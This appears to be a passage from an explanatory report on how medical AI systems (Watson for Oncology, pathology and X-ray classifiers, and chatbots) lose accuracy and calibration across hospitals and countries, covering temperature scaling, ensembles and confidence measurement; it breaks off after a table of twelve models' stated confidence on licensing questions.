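Watson sometimes recommended drugs that were not on sale in China. In a study by Wu and colleagues of 102 Chinese patients with metastatic breast cancer, agreement between Watson and the doctors was only 27.5%, and 40.5% of the disagreements involved CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of targeted drugs that China had not yet approved. Watson also lacked icotinib and Endostar, two drugs developed in China and used by lung specialists there. These accounted for 7 of the 51 disagreements in the study by Liu and colleagues.

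Insurance had an even clearer effect in South Korea. For metastatic colon cancer, agreement between Watson and doctors was 64.2% until the national insurer began to pay for biologic drugs such as bevacizumab. Doctors then started to prescribe them, but Watson still recommended the older chemotherapy, and agreement fell to 20.3%. This was a relationship shift, since the same kind of patient now received a different treatment. In other cases, Watson suggested biologic drugs that insurance did not cover, and some patients refused them because of the cost.

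National guidelines and habits caused many of the other disagreements. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, sorted the 38 Korean stomach cancer cases that did not match a green option. In 19 of them, the Korean doctors followed surgery with S-1, a chemotherapy drug routinely used in Korea but not in the United States. Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation for 13 of these patients and a two-drug combination for the other 6. In Liu and colleagues' lung cancer study, 34 of the 51 disagreements arose because the Chinese doctors gave chemotherapy and radiation one after the other, while Watson recommended both at once. Liu and colleagues say that Chinese patients often cannot tolerate the two together, but they did not test this. Counting this practice and the two Chinese drugs as matches would have raised agreement from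 66% to 93%.

In a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, doctors attributed 33% of their disagreements with Watson to advice inconsistent with the NCCN's American guidelines, so not every mismatch was between America and Asia. Memorial Sloan Kettering's own preferences or outdated content could explain the inconsistency.

In the Korean colon cancer study, 20.2% of treatments for patients aged 70 or over matched a green option, compared with 63.8% for younger patients. Agreement also fell with age in Bangalore. Coiera suggests that doctors may spare older patients with other illnesses the most aggressive treatment. Doctors in New York might do the same, so a low rate among older Koreans does not prove that geography was the problem. Separating the effects of age and geography would require the same comparison by age at an American hospital.

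The diseases also differ. Liu and colleagues report that about 15% of lung cancers in Europe and America have a mutation in the EGFR gene, compared with 50% or more in China. Drugs that target this mutation eventually stop working, and Watson did not support patients at that stage, who made up 14 of the 33 it could not process. This is a covariate shift, because China has more of these patients but Watson would have had no advice for them in New York either. Another patient had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first because they feared Watson's standard treatment would make it spread and kill the patient.

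### Criticism from inside IBM

In July 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to Gizmodo, the documents were slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy health chief of IBM's Watson division, had presented in June and July 2017. Norden also co-authored the Bangalore study. According to the slides, the causes were the small number of synthetic training cases (KFF Health News, *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*) and the reliance on a few specialists' opinions instead of guidelines (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*).

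Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes one example in which Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal haemorrhage for a man with severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this advice came from a test of the system and was not for a real patient. Morris (2018) reports that no patients were harmed and that IBM called the account "not an accurate or timely representation". According to HealthExec, IBM also said the documents were out of date. That may be true of individual errors, but a newer version that still learned from one hospital's preferences would have had the same difficulty abroad.

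IBM no longer offers Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

### Agreement is not correctness

The agreement studies could show whether Watson would fit in with a hospital's existing practice, but not whether its advice was good. Watson and a doctor may agree on the wrong treatment, or choose different treatments that are both right.

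Suwanvecho and colleagues came closest to testing quality, in a study that IBM funded. They paired Watson's green options with the treatments that patients had received at a hospital in Bangkok, 313 pairs in all. The two were identical in 166 pairs. A panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from Watson. It rejected 75 of Watson's options and 47 of the doctors' treatments, including 28 pairs in which it rejected both. An agreement study treats the doctors' choices as correct, so it would have counted the doctors' 47 rejected treatments as right.

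Even this design favoured each side in some way. "Acceptable" meant compliant with the hospital's own practice, which helped its doctors. The study included only patients for whom Watson offered a treatment available in Thailand, which helped Watson by removing one of the main causes of disagreement elsewhere. The panel also never examined the 166 identical pairs, so it could not find mistakes that Watson and the doctors shared.

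Watson can also be compared with written guidelines. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* compared it with the American NCCN guidelines and with Oncoguide, a set of decision trees that represents the Dutch guidelines for colorectal cancer. Agreement varied considerably from case to case in both comparisons. Using both sets of guidelines at least separates whether Watson followed American guidance from whether that guidance suited the Netherlands.

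Some studies compare survival instead. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 235 Chinese patients with stomach cancer. Those whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived 30.0 months on average, and the others lived 16.4. But doctors depart from standard treatment when patients are frail, and patients who refuse it may be too poor to pay. Such patients would probably die sooner whatever Watson recommended, so the difference alone does not show that its advice was better.

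The tests also took place in expert hospitals, but Somashekhar and colleagues thought Watson might be most useful where experts are scarce. An American study of 88 breast cancer patients shows a risk of using it there. After doctors saw Watson's advice, agreement with it rose from 62.5% to 87.9% among those new to breast cancer and stayed at 80.8% among breast cancer experts. The less experienced doctors were more easily swayed, and they may also be less able to notice when the advice does not suit their patients.

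### Why a colour cannot be calibrated

Watson's green label doesn't come with a probability, so nobody can test its calibration. The Thai panel accepted 238 of Watson's 313 green options, or 76%, if the identical treatments count as accepted. If the screen had shown 90% beside each option, Watson would have been overconfident by 14 percentage points, whereas 75% would have been about right on average.

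The panel accepted 59 of the 70 options marked green for colon cancer (84%), but only 12 of 23 for the most advanced breast cancers (52%). These numbers are small, but a doctor in Bangkok could not tell from the colour that advice on advanced breast cancer deserved more doubt.

Watson may have calculated confidence scores internally, since *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy* describes its recommendations as "confidence-ranked". Even without those scores, researchers could use the ranking to test discrimination, which here means whether doctors find green options acceptable more often than yellow ones. The Thai study could not run this test because it included only green options.

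To check Watson's calibration, researchers would have needed a numerical confidence for every treatment option, recorded before anyone judged it. They would also have needed a definition of a right answer, such as approval by a blinded panel that follows national guidelines and considers only treatments local patients can get. The panel would have had to judge every option, including those that matched the doctors' choice, and the researchers would have had to report the patients Watson could not process. At an acceptance rate near 76%, estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes about 280 judged options for each level of confidence.

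Survival would be a more meaningful measure than a panel's approval, but it would be harder to use, because checking whether one treatment gives patients a better chance than another usually takes a randomised trial.

### The same mismatch in language models

No single hospital determines the advice of language models, which learn from text written in many countries, but much of the medical text is American. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Google, tested whether models favour American guidance. The researchers compared the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, to find substantive differences, such as a different first-choice drug or diagnostic threshold. They used Google's Gemini models to turn these differences into 731 pairs of patient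 cases, each with one American and one international case. Seven Gemini models, given the patient's region, then wrote a treatment or diagnostic plan for each case, and an automated grader checked whether the plan followed the right edition.

The table gives averages for the seven models. The first two rows are calculated from the reported gains and gaps.

| Help given to the model | US cases | International cases | Gap in points |
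|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 |
| Web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 |
| The correct regional edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

The correct edition largely closed the gap for most of the larger models. Models given the wrong region's edition produced worse plans than those given none. Outdated guidance did similar harm in a separate test of 630 cases. Watson had a similar problem in Korea, where it kept recommending older chemotherapy.

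The mistakes can be hard to spot. For international patients, the models sometimes used British terms, such as "999" for an ambulance, while applying diagnostic or treatment criteria more typical of the United States. A British doctor might assume from the wording that the advice follows British criteria too.

The 11-point gap comes from cases chosen because the two editions disagree, so it would be smaller for ordinary questions. But it may understate the problem in poorer countries, because the international edition relies heavily on guidelines from Britain, Europe and Oceania. Bergamaschi and colleagues measured adherence to guidelines, not confidence. A model that reported 69% confidence in every plan would have been well calibrated on average for the American cases and overconfident by 11 points for the others.

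A model's country of origin may matter too. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) includes a test of whether models can name the right guideline. OpenAI's American model GPT-5 did better than the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for most regions and institutions, but not for mainland China. No model named the right guideline more than 60% of the time for any country, region or international organisation. This test also measures accuracy, and a model could know what a guideline says without recalling its title.

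Models may also infer where a patient lives from the language of the question. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash gave different advice about seeking emergency care depending on the language. When the prompt said the patient was in the United States, the model applied American norms instead. The study had no reference answers, so it measured neither accuracy nor confidence, and some of the differences may have been appropriate. Still, a Spanish speaker in Texas needs advice that fits Texas. The paper suggests telling the model the patient's location or having it ask.

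The best models may have little or no gap between languages. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested the clinical correctness of answers in English and in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. Medical models small enough to run on local computers were competent in English but unsafe in Hausa, while one of the most capable models available was competent in both. A clinic that uses a small model in Hausa therefore cannot rely on English tests or on a larger model's good results in Hausa.

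## Image classifiers used on scans from another hospital

An image classifier can lose accuracy at a new hospital even if the patients and their disease are the same, because the same tissue looks different there. Pathology laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, stain them to make the cells visible and scan them. The strength of the stain and the make of the scanner affect the colours. Pathologists get used to slides that are slightly pinker than usual, but a neural network may classify the tissue as diseased because of the difference.

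### Tumour detection in five Dutch hospitals

The standard test of this problem uses Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five hospitals in the Netherlands. Three of the hospitals had 3DHistech scanners, and the other two had Philips and Hamamatsu scanners, according to *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025).

For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cut 50 of these slides, ten from each of five hospitals, into about 450,000 small patches. A network must decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. It trains on patches from three hospitals. Researchers use the fourth hospital to choose settings and the fifth, whose slides look the most different, for the final test. Half of the patches from each hospital contain tumour, so prevalence does not shift between hospitals, and guessing would be right 50% of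 the time.

Koh and colleagues trained a standard network ten times with different random starting points:

| Patches from | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| The fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| The fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

The first figure is somewhat inflated because those patches came from the same slides as the training patches. The loss is still large, and it persists. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network classified 96.6% of patches from the training hospitals correctly, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two hospitals.

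Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied a lot between training runs that differed only by chance, and results from the other hospitals did not reliably predict which runs would do well there. When Koh and colleagues selected networks by their accuracy at the training hospitals instead of at the fourth, accuracy rose to 98.7% at the training hospitals and fell to 65.8% at the fifth. Three training methods meant to cope with differences between hospitals did no better than ordinary training.

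To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder to classify, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from the slides' unfamiliar appearance. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, attribute a large part of the loss to batch normalization, a component of many image networks that rescales the values inside the network using averages stored during training. These averages do not fit slides with different colours.

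The difference between hospitals is closest to a covariate shift, since what counts as tumour is the same at each one. The shift is still harmful because the fifth hospital's slides look unlike those in the training data.

The WILDS results concern accuracy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, also measured calibration. The table shows their results for three transformers, a newer type of network, first trained on everyday photographs. It compares validation images, which the researchers count as familiar, with images from the test hospital. The confidence columns add ECE to accuracy. This sum equals the average confidence if a network is overconfident throughout. Seligmann and colleagues found that most networks' confidence is off in the same direction, either too high or too low, on nearly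 all of their predictions.

| Network | Accuracy, validation | ECE | Implied confidence | Accuracy, test hospital | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 92.3% | 6.7% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 16.3% | 98.6% |
| Swin-Tiny | 94.2% | 4.7% | 98.9% | 82.7% | 16.0% | 98.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 88.1% | 10.7% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 18.3% | 98.8% |

The classifiers' accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points at the test hospital, while their confidence stayed at about 99%. ViT-Small's confidence implied that 1.4% of its answers there were wrong, but 17.6% were, about 13 times as many.

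### A hip-fracture model that recognised the X-ray machine

A network can also learn to rely on something that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not part of the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports a clear case. A network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78; 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture.

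The researchers then used the same images to predict facts unrelated to bones. A network predicted the model of X-ray machine with an AUC of 1.00, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. These facts help predict fractures because hospitals handle patients with a suspected fracture differently from others. Department, machine, priority and similar hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, better than the images did.

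Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set to find out what the fracture model relied on. They kept all the X-rays with a fracture and paired each with an X-ray without a fracture from as similar a patient as possible. A model that detects the fracture itself should still rank the X-ray with the fracture higher in each pair.

| X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
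| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% range of 0.46 to 0.58, so it is no better than chance. The model had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures and how the hospital treats them, but almost nothing about what a fracture looks like. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this.

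Models can avoid shortcuts of this kind. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model first located the hip joint and cropped the image around it, which removed much of the irrelevant information. It also kept far more detail than the New York model and learned from more fractures. The New York model was trained on only 572 fractures, and the researchers had retrained only its final stage. However, the Adelaide data offered fewer variables to match on, so that test was less strict.

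A shortcut can produce perfectly calibrated risks at the hospital where the model learned it. For example, a hospital might have one X-ray machine in its emergency department, where 10% of patients have a fracture, and another in a clinic, where 1% do. A model that recognises only the machine would give risks of 10% and 1%, which are correct on average. If a second hospital uses the first type of machine for all its patients, and 3% of them have a fracture, the model will still give 10%, more than three times the true rate. This is a relationship shift, and no test on more images from the first hospital would have detected it.

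Shortcuts can also mislead a doctor who combines the model's output with other information. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a recent fall multiplies the odds by four. The model's estimate is 11% because it already reflects signs of the fall, taken from the machine used and the urgency of the order. The doctor, who knows about the fall, treats this estimate as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, which gives 33%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who reasons this way. The simulated doctor ranked patients slightly worse than a single model that learned from the image and the patient's details together, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.86. The researchers did not measure calibration, which double counting should damage more than ranking.

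### Why neural networks are overconfident

Researchers worked out the main reasons for overconfidence between 2017 and 2019. The first step is the way a network produces a probability. Its last layer gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function converts these scores, z, into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

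With only two answers, the result depends on the gap between their logits, d:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98.2%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. The formula doesn't ensure that a network is right 98.2% of the time when the gap is 4. Whether it is depends on how training sets the size of the logits.

Training makes the gaps between logits too large because it minimises logarithmic loss on the training images. Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly, each with a gap of 4. Its average loss is 0.018. Doubling all the logits would leave every answer the same but reduce the loss to 0.0003. Training therefore keeps raising the network's confidence even after it classifies every training image correctly.

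The extra confidence does harm on new images. If the network is right on 90% of them, doubling the gaps from 4 to 8 leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the average loss from 0.42 to 0.80, because the wrong answers now have a confidence of 99.97%. The best gap for these images would be 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence.

Guo and colleagues found in their 2017 paper that, late in training, the logarithmic loss on test images rose again while the share of wrong answers kept falling slightly, so accuracy improved at the expense of reliable probabilities. They also found that deeper and wider networks tended to be more overconfident, which helps explain why the problem grew as networks became more accurate.

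All of this can happen with images from the training hospital. Unfamiliar images add a further problem, which a very small network can illustrate. Many image networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Suppose a network has a single such unit and only one input, x, the darkness of the stain. Its logit gap in favour of tumour is

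d = 3 × max(0, x − 1) − 1.5

In the training data, normal tissue has a darkness of about 1 and tumour about 2.

| Darkness, x | Logit gap, d | Probability of tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 99.997% |

The network's probabilities are reasonable for slides with a darkness between 1 and 2. A slide with a darkness of 5 is unlike anything in the training data and might come from a laboratory that uses more dye, yet the network gives it a probability of tumour close to 1. The gap between the network's scores for tumour and no tumour grows linearly as the input moves away from the training data.

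*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves a general result about overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its class scores (logits) change linearly with the input. An input that keeps moving away from the training data in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. Except in special cases, the gap between the top score and the others then grows without limit, and the network's confidence approaches 100%.

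The proof shows that ReLU networks have no built-in tendency to become less confident on unfamiliar images. It does not show how confident a network will be on a particular hospital's slides, because pixel values have a maximum and so no real scan can be infinitely far from the training data. The proof also does not apply to transformers, which normalise their internal values, but the transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested were still very overconfident.

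### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularised the simplest remedy, temperature scaling. Developers divide all the logits by a single number, T, before the softmax. They choose the T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled images that the network has not trained on. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but the network's answers stay the same. When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling is the same as the logistic recalibration used for surgical risk scores, with the intercept fixed at 0 and a slope of 1/T.

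Suppose a network has a logit gap of 4 on a set of images, so it reports 98.2% confidence, but only 90% of its answers are right. A confidence of 90% requires a gap of 2.2:

T = 4 / 2.2 = 1.82

At the next hospital, the network has the same gap of 4 but is right only 75% of the time. A confidence of 75% requires a gap of 1.1, so T would have to be 3.64. With the first hospital's T of 1.82, the network reports 90% confidence and is overconfident by 15 points, down from the original 23.

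In other cases, temperature scaling makes the confidence less accurate. Suppose a network's confidence is too low at the first hospital, where it is 82% confident and right 95% of the time. The fitted T is 0.51, which raises its confidence to 95%. If the network is right 80% of the time at the next hospital, its adjusted confidence is 15 points too high there, while the original 82% would have been only 2 points too high.

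Temperature scaling has improved calibration in some experiments and worsened it in others. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of an ordinary network from 12.2% to 6.2% at the Camelyon17 test hospital. On small photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, it increased the ECE from 25.8% to 36.2%. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, fitted temperatures at one Camelyon17 hospital and applied them at another, using eight pretrained models and every possible pair of hospitals. This worsened calibration at the second hospital in 16% of the tests. In a harsher set of tests, where the tissue and the definition of a positive case also changed, it worsened calibration in 61%.

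Changing how a network is trained can sometimes help more. Zhang and colleagues also tested Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels to match, so few training examples have a completely certain answer. At the Camelyon17 test hospital, Mixup's ECE was 2.6%, and its accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training. But on satellite pictures from later years and different regions, its ECE was still 25%, so a method that works on one kind of shift may not work on another.

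Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a simple way to improve temperature scaling. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks, including Camelyon17, chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. When they fitted the temperature, they added about one picture of a texture for every ten ordinary images and labelled it as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration on shifted images across the tasks, even though the textures had nothing to do with medicine.

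The likely reason is that a network is often too confident about the textures, which raises the temperature and lowers its confidence on every image. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. A hospital that uses this method accepts some underconfidence on familiar images to guard against overconfidence on unfamiliar ones.

### Ensembles and the detection of unfamiliar images

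A deep ensemble consists of several networks, typically five to ten, trained separately from different random starting points. The ensemble's probability is the average of theirs. On a familiar image, five networks might give tumour probabilities of 97%, 95%, 98%, 96% and 94%, an average of 96%. On an image from a new hospital, they might give 99%, 95%, 12%, 90% and 34%, an average of only 66%, even though several of the networks are very confident. Their outputs can differ this much because training made them all fit the same images but did little to make their outputs match on other images.

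Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles with other methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, mostly using data with increasing amounts of artificial damage. Every method's calibration got worse as the damage increased, and good calibration on undamaged images did not guarantee it on damaged ones. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged images but fell behind ensembles when the data differed from the training data. Seligmann and colleagues summarise the results as showing that deep ensembles did best overall and that stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights, did worst.

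Artificial blur poorly imitates the differences between laboratories' images, but later tests on real shifts support the main result. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of just three networks were better calibrated than single networks on both familiar and shifted images. For shifted images, applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked better than applying it to the average. Adding textures, which had helped single networks, often made ensembles worse.

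Ensembles depend on disagreement among their members, so they offer little protection against a shortcut that they all learn. Five copies of the New York hip-fracture model would probably all have recognised the X-ray machine, and their average prediction would have been as misleading as a single model's.

Another approach is to identify unfamiliar images and pass them to a person, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each image a score for how unusual it is, and developers use familiar images to choose a threshold. The simplest score is the network's own confidence, but this fails when the network is confident about strange images. Energy is a score that uses information which softmax discards:

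E = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 10 and 6 give a confidence of 98.2%, and so do logits of 5 and 1, because the gap is 4 in both cases. But the first pair has an energy of −10.02 and the second has an energy of −5.02. If most images from the training hospital have an energy near −10, an image with an energy near −5 is suspect. Other detectors use the network's internal description of each image to measure how far it lies from the most similar training images.

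Roschewitz and colleagues tested both ideas as ways to set a separate temperature for each image. The energy method was not significantly better than ordinary temperature scaling when both used the texture pictures. A method based on distance clearly helped with mammograms but made some of the Camelyon17 results worse.

Even a perfect detector of unusual images would not reliably identify the network's mistakes. It might reject every slide from a laboratory with a darker stain, including the many that the network classifies correctly. It would also accept an X-ray from a familiar machine at a hospital where the choice of machine no longer helps predict fractures. Koh and colleagues add that, after a shift in the data, it is hard to keep the share of rejected cases at the level the developers intended. A threshold that sends 5% of slides to a pathologist at one hospital could send half of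 them at another.

### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Many pathology classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on tens of thousands to millions of slides, usually without labels. The foundation model turns each patch of a slide into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers then train a small classifier on the embeddings of their own labelled images. Since the foundation model was trained on slides from many sources, one might hope that its embeddings reflect the tissue and not the hospital.

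*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models and found that their embeddings revealed the hospital more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. For all but one model, the hospital could be identified with 93% to 99% accuracy, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). When classifiers built on the embeddings confused two cancers, the error often came from similar-looking images of another cancer from the same hospital.

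The 2025 study also introduced a robustness index, which is high if images with the most similar embeddings tend to share a tissue or cancer type, and low if they tend to share a hospital. In a later comparison of 20 models, also summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Even together, standardising slide colours and statistically correcting the embeddings for hospital differences did not fully remove the loss of performance at other hospitals.

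A classifier can still work well if it does not use the information about the hospital. Koyun trained small classifiers on patches from one Camelyon17 hospital and tested them at the other four. With all the training labels, the average AUC at the other hospitals ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general model of images and text, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model. These models therefore largely solve the original benchmark's problem when the task is to rank patches.

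When trained and tested on the same dataset, the classifiers were underconfident in 252 of 288 combinations of model, dataset and number of labels. This was largely because Koyun trained them with a fixed penalty that keeps the classifier's weights small and its probabilities moderate. Changing the penalty barely affected which models had the best AUC but completely reordered them by ECE. A ranking of foundation models by calibration may therefore reflect the small classifier on top more than the models themselves.

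Koyun also tested whether more labels from the first hospital improve calibration at the second. They did in 150 of 160 combinations of model and hospital pair, and eight of the ten exceptions involved CLIP. Across all the tests, including the harsher ones with different tissue, extra labels mostly made calibration worse when the AUC in the new setting was below about 0.85. This is probably because extra labels make a classifier more confident, which is justified only if what it has learned also holds in the new setting. The 0.85 threshold comes from a single experimental set-up, but the result suggests that a hospital should check how well a model ranks the hospital's own cases before asking the developer for more data from elsewhere.

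The average expected calibration error (ECE) also varied about twice as much between the hospitals that received a classifier as between those that supplied the training data. Good calibration at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will be well calibrated at the next.

A change of scanner alone can make a classifier's probabilities less reliable. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study that digitised identical slides on different devices. Calibration changed with the scanner even when the AUC stayed largely stable, and neither larger models nor more pretraining reliably prevented this. Van Calster and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that when prediction models of any kind are used in a new place, their calibration usually worsens more than their discrimination.

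Several groups are trying to make the embeddings less sensitive to the equipment. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) add a term to the training objective that reduces differences between scanners while the model learns a specific task. The 2026 paper on contrastive fine-tuning describes training the model to give similar embeddings to patches of the same tissue with different stains and from different scanners. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training of ten models for the same purpose. These methods address the cause instead of adjusting the probabilities afterwards. However, a more robust embedding does not guarantee a calibrated classifier, so developers still need to measure calibration at new hospitals.

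*SCALE* (2026) notes that evaluations of pathology models almost never report calibration. It tested eight models, and all of them had a markedly higher calibration error on patches where pathologists disagreed than on patches where they agreed. An average over easy and difficult patches can hide this difference, although pathologists are most likely to want a second opinion on the difficult ones.

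In radiology, the effect of a new scanner on a model's performance depends on the type of scan. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that performance fell in 11 of 14 tests. The average loss was largest for magnetic resonance imaging, moderate for X-rays and minimal for computed tomography (CT). The researchers suggest that the settings that vary between scanners affect some kinds of image more than others.

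Pretraining seems to help calibration in radiology too. Roschewitz and colleagues tested chest X-ray classifiers from one collection on images from another, and mammogram classifiers on images from other machines. Across their eight tasks, networks that started from a foundation model were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. The benefit came from the pretraining, not from the models' larger size. Temperature scaling with texture pictures still improved the pretrained networks' calibration, so pretraining had not fully corrected it. Most of the foundation models were trained on ordinary photographs, and the only medical one was a general biomedical model, so the results may not apply to models built specifically for radiology.

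A few local images can greatly improve accuracy. Koh and colleagues gained 12 points at the fifth hospital by adding a single slide. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) reports a similar result for classifiers that use foundation models to grade prostate cancer. Adding even a small share of slides from the second site, the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, to the training data quickly improved performance there.

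## Chatbots asked how sure they are of medical answers

An image classifier computes a probability for each possible answer, but a chatbot writes sentences such as "this is most likely viral", which come without a percentage. Anyone who wants a percentage has to choose a method for getting one, and different methods can give very different figures for the same answer.

### Word probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

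A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice question, the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" each stand for a complete answer, so the softmax function can turn their logits into confidence figures, as in an image classifier.

A model's confidence is harder to measure when its answers are open-ended, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and each wording has its own probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". A low probability for one wording may only mean that there are many others. A method called P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model a question with a proposed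 answer, asking whether the answer is true, and measuring the probability of the token "True".

Stated confidence is simpler because the user asks for a percentage, which works with any chatbot and costs almost nothing. But the model generates that percentage as text, and it may write "90%" because people often write that, regardless of how often such answers are right.

Researchers can estimate a chatbot's confidence by asking it the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measuring how often the answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues collected 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. The method takes a lot of computation, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

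*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* put each case to the models 20 times and found that agreement among the answers was better calibrated than stated confidence. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21 for the first stated percentage and 0.12 for one measure of agreement. For Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it fell only from 0.34 to 0.27, although a hybrid of agreement and stated confidence reached 0.19. The uncertainty is large, and the 95% range for Claude's first stated percentage (0.24 to 0.44) overlaps the hybrid's (0.13 to 0.31).

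The figures also respond differently when a conversation continues. In *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones well. It barely moved when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer, and changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer. Stated confidence moved mostly in one small model, where it depended on the conversation's length, not on new evidence.

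### Twelve models on licensing questions

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, measured the stated confidence of twelve models. They took 655 questions from the 2023 licensing examinations in five specialties, including psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery, and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, for a total of 1,965. Each model had to choose an answer and divide 100% confidence among the four options. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

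| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

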